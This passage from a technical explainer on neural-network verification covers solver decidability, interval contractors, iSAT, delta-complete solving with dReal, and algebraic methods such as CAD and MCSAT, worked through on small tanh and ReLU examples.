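y′ = y + τ·v·sin θ
θ′ = θ + τ·u

If the speed can vary, the first two equations multiply one state variable by the sine or cosine of another. A ReLU controller doesn't remove this difficulty, because the BMC formula contains the plant's equations as well as the network's. In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues argue that methods for piecewise-linear networks therefore don't extend to most closed loops. One could train a ReLU network to imitate the plant, as Akintunde and colleagues did for the pendulum, but Ivanov and colleagues object that it is unclear what a proof about the imitation implies for the real plant.

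### The ladder of decidability

Each new ingredient makes the solver's problem harder:

| Constraints may contain | Can an algorithm always decide them? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, joined only by "and" | Yes, in polynomial time | Network without activation functions |
| Sums, joined by "and" and "or" | Yes, NP-complete | ReLU network |
| Products of variables as well | Yes, but the standard method can take doubly exponential time | ReLU controller with a polynomial plant |
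| Exponentials as well | Unknown; yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Sigmoid, tanh or LSTM network |
| Sines as well | No, even with a single variable | Pendulum, steered car |

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete because it can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 0 when all three are 0 and otherwise 1, exactly like the clause (r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃). A network can add up one such expression per clause, and the formula is satisfiable if the total can equal the number of clauses. Bollig also gives an expression that forces each input to be 0 or 1:

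ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 = 0

Nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) is the theory of polynomial constraints, which can multiply variables together as well as add them. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that it is decidable. The usual method in practice is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides space into regions where no polynomial in the formula changes sign. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) reports that CAD's running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If it took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for n variables, five variables would take about 4 billion steps and six would take about 18 billion billion. Practical solvers are often much faster than this worst case, but an unrolled network can have thousands of variables.

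Macintyre and Wilkie proved that an algorithm exists for deciding formulas with polynomials and exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this unproved conjecture about transcendental numbers is that the exponential function creates no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from its known laws.

Sines make the problem undecidable because a formula can use them to define the whole numbers. The constraints sin(p) = 0 and 3 < p < 4 force p to be π, and then sin(p·x) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number. A formula can therefore express that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. The problem is undecidable even with one variable, though the proof is more elaborate.

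This proof of impossibility requires x to range over all real numbers. In a bounded check, every variable usually has a finite range, and such a constraint picks out only finitely many points in that range. The proof then no longer applies, although this doesn't by itself provide an algorithm.

### Why some solutions cannot be checked

If linear constraints with rational coefficients have a solution, they have a rational one, which a solver can write down and substitute back. Polynomial constraints sometimes have only irrational solutions. For example, x² = 2 has no rational solution, but a solver can store √2 exactly as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2". Such numbers, the roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, are called algebraic. Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, note that every satisfiable polynomial formula has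 a solution in algebraic numbers, so standard solvers search only among these.

The only real solution of eˣ = 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, which is transcendental, meaning that it is not the root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. A solver can calculate as many of its digits as needed but can't store it in the form used for √2. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues add that for formulas with transcendental functions, no general algorithm can decide whether a proposed solution is correct.

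The difficulty is in testing whether two expressions are equal. A program can calculate more and more digits of each until the digits differ, but if the expressions are equal, that never happens, and the program has no way to determine whether to stop.

Properties that hold or fail by a clear margin are much easier to settle than those that hold or fail narrowly. In the one-neuron network, three inputs of 0.5 lead to a value of h₃ between 0.670 and 0.671. That is enough to confirm a violation of the 0.65 limit, even though h₃ has no exact decimal form. After one step, h can exceed 0.46211715726, but only because tanh(0.5) is larger by about 10⁻¹⁴. A solver that works to 12 decimal places can't distinguish the two numbers.

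### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's exponential function problem

Substitution can sometimes reduce the verification of a single layer of sigmoid or tanh neurons to a problem about polynomials. In the first step of the one-neuron network, let E = e²ˣ, where x is the first input. Then h₁ = (E − 1)/(E + 1), which exceeds 0.65 only if E is above about 4.71. Since x is at most 0.5, E is at most e, or about 2.72, so the answer is UNSAT. The next step involves e raised to the power h₁, which is already a fraction containing E, so the substitution no longer removes the exponential. Each further step of unrolling adds another level of nested exponentials.

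Ivanov and colleagues used the same kind of substitution to prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. One of the assumptions they call mild is that e raised to each neuron's constant is rational. This is never true when the constant is a rational number other than 0, so a constant stored as 0.3 doesn't qualify, although one could replace it with a nearby number that does. For deeper networks, their result depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

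Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

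It is easy to translate such networks into formulas with exponentials, as with tanh above. To go the other way, one has to build logarithms and multiplication out of activation functions. For x ≥ 1, ln x is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, the proof uses inverse functions, which a formula can express by fixing a neuron's output and asking for its input:

σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)
2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
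NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

The expression σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) simplifies to ln x. Logarithms can express multiplication, because c = a·b for positive numbers exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and exponentials, because y = eˣ means x = ln y. Tarski's question covers statements with "for all" as well as "there exists", while a verification query contains only "there exists". Isac and colleagues used another result by Macintyre and Wilkie to close this gap.

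A verifier that always gave a correct answer for these networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem. But this half of the proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the result shows that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem is, but not whether verification might be easier.

Verifying linear properties of a sigmoid network is known to be decidable if a small error is allowed. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any linear property of a network's outputs into the question of whether one output of a slightly larger network can reach 0. Earlier work had shown that this kind of question is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks if an answer within a tolerance ε of 0 is acceptable. The problem is not known to be decidable for sigmoid networks when the answer must be exact, and even the approximate version can be very slow to solve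 because it is NP-complete.

### Three ways around the problem

One way to handle nonlinear arithmetic is to use intervals. The solver calculates a range guaranteed to contain the value of each expression, and discards ranges of inputs that can't satisfy the formula. If it discards every input, the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise it may only be able to report that the formula is delta-satisfiable, meaning satisfiable once every constraint is loosened by a small tolerance.

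Another approach is to reason algebraically. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues' solver, built into Yices, first treats each exponential or sine as an unknown number, which leaves a formula that polynomial methods can handle. If a proposed solution gives one of these unknowns an impossible value, the solver adds a polynomial bound that excludes it and tries again.

A solver can also bound each curve with linear pieces and refine them where they are too loose. Marabou does this for sigmoid and tanh so that it can keep using its linear methods. As with the boxes in the first section, if the linear version is UNSAT, so is the original formula. If the linear version is SAT, the solver checks the solution against the real curves and, if it doesn't fit, adds constraints that rule it out.

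## How do interval-based solvers search for a violation?

An interval solver gives each variable a range of possible values and keeps shrinking the ranges. It discards values only when it has shown that they can't satisfy the formula, so if any variable has no values left, the formula is UNSAT. The current ranges together form a "box", which is a rectangle for two variables, an ordinary box for three, and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more.

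### Shrinking ranges with contractors

Interval constraint propagation (ICP) uses arithmetic on ranges to narrow each variable in a constraint. Adding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and multiplying them gives the range from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues give the example h = x + y, where h lies in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10]. The sum x + y lies in [5, 13], so h shrinks to [5, 9]. Rearranging the constraint as y = h − x gives [2, 8], so y shrinks to [4, 8]. The range of x stays the same. A procedure that narrows the ranges in one constraint is called a contractor.

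Contractors work on constraints with a single operation. Before the search starts, the solver therefore breaks each constraint into primitive ones and adds an auxiliary variable for every intermediate result. The first step of the one-neuron network becomes

a = 0.5·h₀
z = a + x₀
h₁ = tanh(z)

If the solver has no contractor for tanh, the last line needs an exponential, and the form of the constraint affects how tightly the solver can bound h₁. The previous section used h₁·(E + 1) = E − 1, with E = e²ᶻ. When z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, E lies between 0.368 and 2.718. E − 1 can then be as large as 1.718 and E + 1 as small as 1.368, so contraction allows h₁ to be as large as 1.718/1.368 = 1.256, although its true maximum is 0.462. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of E as independent, and so combines the largest E in one with the smallest E in the other. The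 equivalent constraint (1 − h₁)·(E + 1) = 2 contains E only once, and contraction then gives the correct range, −0.462 to 0.462.

This is the dependency problem, the main weakness of boxes. It is why bounding the neurons separately gave only y ≤ 2 for the two-neuron ReLU network in the first section. To do better, the solver has to divide the box. Here, cutting the range of x₁ at 0.5 is enough, because contraction then empties both halves.

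### The sigmoid's contractor

Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, built a contractor for the sigmoid. Take the constraint y = σ(x), with x in [x₁, x₂] and y in [y₁, y₂]. The sigmoid is continuous and always increasing, so its values at the endpoints of a range bound all its values in between. Its inverse has the same property. Writing ∩ for the overlap of two ranges, the contractor calculates

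forwards: new range of y = [y₁, y₂] ∩ [σ(x₁), σ(x₂)]
backwards: new range of x = [x₁, x₂] ∩ [σ⁻¹(y₁), σ⁻¹(y₂)]

where σ⁻¹(y) = −ln(1/y − 1) for y between 0 and 1. If y is 0 or less, the contractor sets the inverse to −∞, and if y is 1 or more, to +∞.

Suppose y = σ(x), with x in [−1, 2] and y in [0.6, 0.95]. The forward step computes σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 and σ(2) ≈ 0.881, which shrinks y's interval to [0.6, 0.881]. The backward step computes σ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.405, which shrinks x's interval to [0.405, 2]. Apart from rounding, this is the smallest box that keeps every solution.

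One can also express the sigmoid y using operations the solver already has, as 1 = y·(1 + e⁻ˣ). Because x appears only once, the ranges are equally tight, but the solver has to run several contractors instead of one. This fits the tests by Grundt and colleagues, in which the special contractor performed at least as well as the composed version.

The same method works for tanh, whose inverse is tanh⁻¹(h) = ½·ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)). Sine is harder to handle because it rises and falls, so it may reach its largest value inside the range of x instead of at an endpoint.

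### The one-neuron network by hand

At k = 2, the solver checks whether h₀, h₁ or h₂ can exceed 0.65. Contracting forwards from h₀ = 0 gives upper limits of 0.462 for h₁ and 0.624 for h₂, the same as in the second section. All three values stay below 0.65, so the solver returns UNSAT without dividing a range.

At k = 3, forward contraction gives h₃ at most 0.671, so h₃ > 0.65 is the only comparison left. Boolean propagation makes it true, and the solver can work backwards from it:

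- If h₃ is above 0.65, the input to the third tanh is above tanh⁻¹(0.65) = 0.775.
- That input is 0.5·h₂ + x₂, and 0.5·h₂ is at most 0.312, so x₂ is at least 0.463.
- Since x₂ is at most 0.5, h₂ is at least 2 × (0.775 − 0.5), or about 0.551.
- The input to the second tanh is then at least tanh⁻¹(0.551) = 0.619, which makes x₁ at least 0.388 and h₁ at least 0.238.
- Finally, x₀ is at least tanh⁻¹(0.238) = 0.243.

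| Variable | Range after going forwards | Range after going backwards |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.243 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | −0.462 to 0.462 | 0.238 to 0.462 |
| x₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.388 to 0.5 |
| h₂ | −0.624 to 0.624 | 0.551 to 0.624 |
| x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.463 to 0.5 |
| h₃ | −0.671 to 0.671 | 0.65 to 0.671 |

Another pass doesn't shrink the box any further. Contraction has removed about 99.9% of the possible input combinations without trying any of them, but the remaining box still contains both violations and harmless runs. At the top corner, with all three inputs at 0.5, h₃ is 0.671. At the bottom corner, with inputs of 0.243, 0.388 and 0.463, h₃ is only 0.603. Each input's lower limit is correct when the other two inputs are as large as possible, but no violation has all three inputs at their lower limits.

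### Dividing ranges and learning from conflicts

When contraction can't narrow the intervals any further, the solver has to guess. *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* (Fränzle, Herde et al., 2007) describes iSAT, an algorithm that combines ICP with the conflict-driven search of a modern SAT solver. Its three implementations are HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3.

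A decision in iSAT can halve the range of a number as well as set a Boolean variable. The solver keeps one half and ignores the other until it backtracks. The *iSAT3 Manual* (Scheibler, 2016) illustrates this with the constraint x·y = 8, where x and y both lie between 2 and 4. At first, contraction cannot narrow either range, because every x in that range has a matching y. If the solver then keeps the half where x is at least 3, contraction lowers the upper limit of y to 8/3. HySAT and iSAT always decide by dividing a range, while iSAT3 first sets the truth values of comparisons that it already has.

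After each decision, the solver alternates between Boolean propagation and ICP until neither produces anything new. A conflict arises if a range becomes empty or every literal in a clause becomes false. iSAT then traces the conflict to its cause and learns a clause, as an ordinary SAT solver does.

In the one-neuron network at k = 4, for example, both h₃ and h₄ can exceed 0.65, so contraction doesn't determine which comparison to pursue. Suppose the solver halves the range of x₀ and keeps x₀ ≥ 0, then halves the range of x₂ and keeps x₂ ≤ 0. Since h₂ is at most 0.624, h₃ is now at most tanh(0.312) = 0.302, and h₄ is at most tanh(0.151 + 0.5) = 0.572. Neither can exceed 0.65, so the solver has reached a conflict.

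The limits of 0.302 and 0.572 depend on x₂ ≤ 0 and on the original limits of the other inputs. They don't depend on the guess x₀ ≥ 0, because raising the lower limit of x₀ doesn't lower the upper limit of anything. The solver therefore learns x₂ > 0, undoes both guesses, and keeps this fact for the rest of the search. More often, several guesses contribute to a conflict, and the learned clause joins several limits like x₂ > 0 with "or".

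### One search or two

In the standard design, CDCL(T), a theory solver that uses ICP has to divide ranges in a separate search. It returns to the SAT solver only whether the chosen comparisons can all hold and, if they can't, usually which of them conflict.

iSAT has just one search. Limits such as x₂ > 0 have the same standing as Boolean literals, so the solver can guess them, derive them and put them in learned clauses, even if they appear nowhere in the original formula. What it learns in one part of the box can then save work in another part, including under a different choice of comparisons. Fränzle and colleagues argue that the methods that made SAT solvers fast therefore carry over to nonlinear arithmetic.

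Interval-based solvers have handled formulas with several thousand arithmetic constraints and thousands of variables. The conclusion of Herde's (2011) doctoral thesis on the algorithm reports formulas with tens of thousands of Boolean and real variables. These counts don't predict much about neural networks, because long chains of curved functions are harder to solve than their number suggests. Scheibler and colleagues found that iSAT3 struggled with even a few steps of a cart-pole controller until they added special contractors.

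### When the solver stops

Contraction can continue forever, as it does for the constraints x = 0.5·y and y = x with both variables between 0 and 1. The only solution is x = y = 0. Each pass halves the upper limits, but they never reach 0. iSAT therefore ignores any new limit that improves on the old one by less than a threshold called minimum progress. With a threshold of 0.001, contraction stops when both upper limits are about 0.002.

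Ignoring an improvement is safe, because the solver only keeps some values that it could have removed. But the wider ranges can force it to make more guesses later. Scheibler and colleagues point out that with a lower threshold, the solver may have to store millions of additional limits.

They also found that the order of contraction matters. If x changes under the constraints h₁ = x + h₂ and h₂ = x², a solver that updates h₁ first must update it again after updating h₂. Updating h₂ first avoids the repeat. Sorting the constraints in advance only partly solves this, because contractors work in both directions, and breaking a network and its plant into primitive constraints creates hundreds of such chains.

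Halving could also continue forever, so iSAT has a minimum splitting width and never divides a range narrower than that. If every range is too narrow to divide and contraction finds no conflict, the solver returns the box as a candidate solution. Each primitive constraint, taken separately, has a solution somewhere in such a box, but there may be no single point that satisfies all of them.

With a minimum splitting width of 0.3, iSAT could return the box in the table above, in which every range is narrower than 0.3. That box contains a violation, but one can't tell this from the candidate alone, since its bottom corner is not a violation. For the two-neuron ReLU network, the solver can return a candidate that contains no violation. If the minimum splitting width is 1, it can't divide the ranges of x₁ and x₂, so it returns the whole square as a candidate for y > 1, although y never exceeds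 1.

Scheibler writes that most candidate boxes contain a solution or have one nearby, and recommends rerunning the solver with smaller thresholds when in doubt. For a network, it is usually easier to pick a point in the box, such as the top corner, and calculate the network's run forwards with interval arithmetic, since the inputs determine everything else. In the one-neuron network, this gives h₃ between 0.670 and 0.671, which confirms a violation. If the chosen point is not a violation, another point in the box may still be one.

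iSAT3 can also return a definite SAT, but only if it can show that all values in the final ranges satisfy the formula. The manual has an example in which x starts at 0.5 and the system alternately adds 2 and halves the result. The solver's BMC mode asks whether x can exceed 3.5 at the last step, first for k = 0, then for k = 1, and so on. It returns UNSAT up to k = 4 and SAT at k = 5, with the run 0.5, 2.5, 1.25, 3.25, 1.625, 3.625. A computer can store all these numbers exactly, so each range shrinks to a single point. The output of a tanh neuron is almost never a number that a computer can store exactly, so a candidate solution is the usual result for networks.

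### Rounding outwards

An UNSAT result proves there is no violation only if the solver never discards a solution, and ordinary rounding could discard one. The contractors therefore round each lower limit down, and each upper limit up, to a number the computer can store. This makes the ranges slightly too wide but keeps every solution inside them.

The intervals' extra width can build up over thousands of operations, and exponentials can magnify it. For long runs of their cart-pole system, Scheibler and colleagues replaced the usual 64-bit numbers with longer ones, which make calculations slower.

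Outward rounding also relies on the computer's mathematical library. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) describes an error in a standard C library that was then part of the latest version of Ubuntu Linux. When rounding up, the library calculated the sine of −2.437592 as more than 10⁵³, although the correct value is about −0.647. This error could cause mistakes in any solver that used the library.

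One approach turns an UNSAT run into a proof that a separate program can check. To show that y = x and y = x² have no solution with x between 1.5 and 2 and y between 1 and 2, an example run divides the range of x into [1.5, 1.6], [1.6, 1.7] and [1.7, 2], and rules out each part. The checker has to confirm that the constraints fail on every part and that the parts cover the whole range. This is easy here because x² is at least 2.25 and y is at most 2. The length of the proof grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the run. But the checker also has to establish basic facts about functions such as sine, and it couldn't confirm every UNSAT answer.

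### Delta-satisfiability

"Candidate solution" is a vague answer, because it depends on the thresholds and on how the solver happened to divide the box. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed an answer with an exact meaning. They write a formula φ as a box of allowed values together with clauses of equations:

(f₁₁(x) = 0 ∨ f₁₂(x) = 0 ∨ …) ∧ (f₂₁(x) = 0 ∨ …) ∧ …

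For a tolerance δ > 0, the δ-weakening φ^δ keeps the same box but replaces every equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ. The formula φ is delta-satisfiable if φ^δ is satisfiable. A procedure is delta-complete if it always ends with one of two correct answers:

- unsat: φ has no solution.
- delta-sat: φ^δ has a solution.

Any solution of φ also satisfies φ^δ, so every satisfiable formula is delta-satisfiable. If φ has no solution but φ^δ has one, both "unsatisfiable" and "delta-satisfiable" are correct answers.

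Inequalities fit this form with an extra variable. The constraint g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v can be any number from 0 to some upper bound on g. The weakened version amounts to g(x) ≥ −δ. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues state the rules directly for each kind of constraint, and they drop constraints of the form g(x) ≠ 0 because any point satisfies them once there is a tolerance.

In the one-neuron network, the claim that h₃ can be at least 0.671 is false, because the largest possible value of h₃ is about 0.6706. With δ = 0.001, the weakened claim is that h₃ can be at least 0.670, which is true. A delta-complete solver may therefore return either delta-sat or unsat, and in this example forward contraction is precise enough to return unsat. With δ = 0.00001, even the weakened claim is false, so unsat is the only correct answer.

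The tolerance also depends on how one writes a constraint. The equations f(x) = 0 and 1000·f(x) = 0 have the same solutions, but for the same δ, the second allows only a thousandth as much error in f.

### How a delta-complete solver works

Gao and colleagues proved that this weaker problem is decidable for any formula whose variables are bounded and whose functions are computable to any chosen precision. These functions include sine, which makes the exact problem undecidable when variables are unbounded. Their procedure places a grid of points over the box, fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. It then computes each function at every grid point with an error below δ/8 and treats an equation as satisfied if the result is within δ/2 of zero.

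- If some grid point satisfies every clause, the true values there are within δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 of zero. The weakened formula has a solution, and the answer is delta-sat.
- If no grid point does, then at each one some clause fails, with all its functions at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 away from zero. Elsewhere they can be at most δ/4 closer, which still leaves δ/8. No point in the box is a solution, and the answer is unsat.

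Checking every grid point is impractical, since ten variables ranging from 0 to 1 with a spacing of 0.001 give about 10³⁰ points. But checking a single point is quick, which is the main reason the problem is only NP-complete for polynomials, exponentials and sines. The proof requires a limit on how deeply functions are nested. An unrolled network can stay within this limit by using one variable per step, as the BMC formula does, because each equation then contains a single tanh however long the horizon is.

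A practical solver replaces the grid with ICP. It keeps a list of boxes and works through them as follows:

1. Take a box from the list and contract it until nothing changes.
2. If the box is empty, discard it.
3. Otherwise, calculate the range of each function f over the box. If any of these ranges is at least δ wide, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list.
4. If every range is narrower than δ, return delta-sat.
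5. If the list is empty, return unsat.

Gao and colleagues gave this version in 2014. The 2012 version stops when the sides of the box are shorter than a length chosen in advance to suit δ. Delta-sat is easier to justify with the newer test. Contraction keeps a box only if the calculated range of each f contains 0. If each range is also narrower than δ, then |f(x)| is below δ for every f at every point in the box, so every point satisfies the weakened formula.

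Contractors must meet three conditions, and Gao and colleagues show that delta-completeness can fail if any one of them is missing. They must never enlarge a box, or the search may not end. They must never remove a real solution, or a contractor could empty every box and the solver would always return unsat. The range of f over any box they leave must also contain 0. Without this last condition, a contractor for x² + 1 = 0 with x between −1 and 1 could shrink the interval to the single point 1. This would remove no solutions, because there are none, but the solver would then return delta-sat for a point where x² + 1 is 2.

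*dReal* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) presented an open-source solver based on this approach. The solver follows the CDCL(T) design with ICP as the theory solver, so it runs a SAT search as well as an ICP search. According to *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal* (Bae, Kong and Gao, 2015), the SAT search comes from an existing solver, opensmt, and the constraints can include solutions of differential equations. A BMC formula can therefore describe a plant that moves continuously between the controller's decisions.

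In bounded model checking, unsat from a delta-complete solver means the system is safe for k steps, with no tolerance involved. A delta-sat answer means changes of at most δ to the constraints could make it unsafe. Gao and colleagues argue that this is still useful, because a system is hardly safe in practice if such a small change can make it unsafe. The argument is good when the change resembles something physical, such as a slightly stronger gust of wind, but weaker for a neural network, because the tolerance also applies to the equations that define the neurons. A neuron that computes tanh exactly as written doesn't have an error of δ at each step, and the combined effect of many such errors can be much larger than δ.

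### How the tolerance accumulates

We can derive how much larger. Let F be the function that computes the next state, so an exact run satisfies h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)). Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the successors of two states under the same input differ by at most L times as much as the states themselves. In the one-neuron network, L is 0.5, because the network halves its memory and tanh is never steeper than 1.

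A solver working with the weakened formula may return values g(0), g(1), …, g(k) that satisfy each equation only to within δ:

|g(t+1) − F(g(t), x(t))| ≤ δ

Let h(0), h(1), …, h(k) be the exact run with the same inputs and the same starting state, and let e(t) = |g(t) − h(t)| be the error after t steps. At the start, e(0) = 0. By the triangle inequality,

e(t+1) ≤ |g(t+1) − F(g(t), x(t))| + |F(g(t), x(t)) − F(h(t), x(t))| ≤ δ + L·e(t)

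Each step thus adds a new error of at most δ and multiplies the old error by at most L. Applying this k times gives

e(k) ≤ δ·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

For L ≠ 1, the sum in brackets equals (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1). The table shows its value:

| L | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 113 | about 6,650 |

For L = 0.5, the error stays below 2δ at any horizon, because each step at least halves the existing error and adds at most δ. The comparison with the safety limit adds up to another δ. If a solver returns delta-sat for "h exceeds 0.65" with δ = 0.001, then h exceeds 0.647 in some exact run of the network, which is nearly as informative as an exact answer.

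For L = 1.5, as in a single tanh neuron that multiplies its memory by 1.5, the error bound after 20 steps is about 6.65 when δ is 0.001. The neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1, so this bound doesn't narrow down where the exact run ends. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require a δ of about 0.0000015, and a smaller δ usually means the solver must examine more boxes.

This is a worst case, and the real error can be far smaller. Because tanh is steep only near 0, the neuron with weight 1.5 multiplies an error by close to 1.5 per step only while its state stays near 0. With no input, the state settles near 0.86 or −0.86, where each step multiplies an error by about 0.4.

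With many neurons, one can measure the error as the largest difference in any single neuron. For tanh, L is then at most the largest sum of absolute recurrent weights entering any one neuron. If each of 100 neurons receives 100 recurrent weights of 0.1, L can be as large as 10, and the bound after 20 steps exceeds 10¹⁹·δ, which is too large to be useful at any practical tolerance. In a closed loop, F includes the plant as well as the controller, so an unstable plant can magnify errors even if the network does not.

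An unsat answer still holds for the exact formula. After a delta-sat answer, one can run the exact system on the inputs that the solver returns, as with a candidate solution. If that run is safe, one can run the solver again with a smaller δ. If every exact run is safe but one comes extremely close to a violation, δ may have to be reduced many times before the answer changes to unsat. If an exact run reaches the limit without crossing it, a delta-complete solver can return delta-sat for every δ.

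## How do algebraic and linearizing solvers handle the same formulas?

Interval solvers enclose every variable in a range, so they can seldom confirm an exact solution. Algebraic solvers work directly with the polynomials and can return an exact solution such as √2. Linearizing solvers replace each curve with straight lines and use a linear solver to search for a solution.

### Dividing the plane into cells

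As mentioned earlier, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) divides space into cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Suppose the formula asks for a point inside the unit circle whose coordinates add up to more than 1.5:

x² + y² < 1 ∧ x + y > 1.5

CAD starts by finding the values of x where the picture on the vertical line through x changes. This "projection" uses two calculations:

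- The discriminant of a polynomial is 0 where two of its roots merge. For the circle it is 4(1 − x²), which is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1.
- The resultant of two polynomials is 0 where they share a root, so it locates the points where two curves cross. For the circle and the line x + y = 1.5 it is 2x² − 3x + 1.25, which is never 0 for a real x. The line misses the circle.

The x-axis therefore has five parts. In the second phase, "lifting", CAD picks one x from each part and calculates the heights at which the curves cross the vertical line there. Those heights, and the gaps between them, give the cells:

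| Part of the x-axis | Sample x | Heights of the curves | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | −2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| x = −1 | −1 | 0 and 2.5 | 5 |
| −1 < x < 1 | 0 | −1, 1 and 1.5 | 7 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 5 |
| x > 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 3 |

The solver checks one test point in each of the 23 cells. Only the cell inside the circle satisfies x² + y² < 1, and its test point (0, 0) gives x + y = 0, which violates the constraint on x + y. The formula is therefore UNSAT, with no numerical tolerance involved.

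With more variables, projection removes one variable at a time and takes resultants of resultants, which is a main reason CAD's running time is doubly exponential. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst-case degree that grows like d to the power 2ⁿ, for n variables and polynomials of degree d. The traditional method also finishes every projection before it builds any cell (*Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints*, 2020).

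### Computing only the cells near a conflict

Jovanović and de Moura's NLSAT algorithm avoids building most of the cells. It picks a real value for one variable at a time, much as a SAT solver guesses truth values, and uses CAD only when no value satisfies the constraints. *A Modern View on MCSat* (Hader, Jauschneg and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers extended NLSAT to other theories under the name MCSAT, for "model-constructing satisfiability". The solvers Yices2 and SMT-RAT use MCSAT, and Z3 contains the original NLSAT. Like iSAT, MCSAT searches over truth values and numbers together, but it guesses exact numbers, while iSAT guesses ranges.

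Gallego-Hernández and colleagues illustrate the search with an example that includes these constraints:

x² = y ∧ (y = −1 ∨ y = 2)

1. The constraint x² = y is a clause by itself, so the solver makes it true.
2. The solver guesses that y = −1 is true.
3. No real number has a square of −1, so x has no possible value left. This is a conflict.
4. The solver learns the clause (x² ≠ y ∨ y ≥ 0), which rules out every negative y as well as −1.
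5. It backtracks and makes y = −1 false, which forces y = 2. It can then set x to √2, and the answer is SAT.

The learned clause has to exclude much more than the single value that failed. In the circle example, suppose the solver tries x = 2 when x² + y² < 1 must hold. Then y² would have to be below −3, which is impossible. If the solver excluded only x = 2, it could try 2.1 next, then 2.2, and so on. To avoid this, it uses CAD to calculate the cell containing x = 2, which is x > 1, the bottom row of the table. It learns that either x² + y² < 1 is false or x ≤ 1, and never builds the cells to the left.

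Learned clauses may contain new constraints like x ≤ 1, but these must come from a finite set. Hader and colleagues point out that a solver that could keep learning x > 1, x > 2, x > 3 and so on might never finish. CAD guarantees a finite set because it produces only finitely many cells from finitely many polynomials.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that irrational values such as √2 can become coefficients in the remaining polynomials, so the solver has to calculate with them exactly. These values can become unwieldy over many time steps. For example, if each step takes the square root of the previous value, starting from 2, the value after ten steps is a root of x¹⁰²⁴ − 2 and of no nonzero polynomial of lower degree with rational coefficients.

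cvc5 uses a related method called cylindrical algebraic coverings, which also extends a partial assignment one variable at a time. For the next variable, it excludes intervals of values, then tries a value outside them unless they cover the whole real line.

### Recent advances on polynomial constraints

NLSAT spends much of its running time constructing cells, and computing resultants of high-degree polynomials is the slow part. Promies and colleagues make the cells smaller but simpler. When a cell would have a complicated curve as an edge, their method puts a straight edge, such as y = 3, between the curve and the failed guess. Computing a resultant with that edge only requires substituting 3 for y in the other polynomial.

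This leaves a gap between the straight edge and the curve. The next guess can fall in the gap, the solver can put another straight edge inside it, and this can repeat forever. Promies and colleagues prevent this by simplifying only curves above a certain degree, and they raise that degree as the number of simplified cells grows. Out of 1,684 problems that required cell construction, their best version solved 58 more than the unmodified solver (30 SAT and 28 UNSAT) with a one-minute limit. Sloping edges that followed the curve more closely helped less, probably because their coefficients became long fractions.

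Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver*, combine MCSAT with local search. Local search starts with a value for every variable, measures how badly the formula fails there, and moves to a point where it fails less. Earlier versions moved along a line and could get stuck. Take these two constraints, starting from (0, 0, 2):

x² + y² < z²
(x − 3)² + y² + (z + 0.5)² < 7

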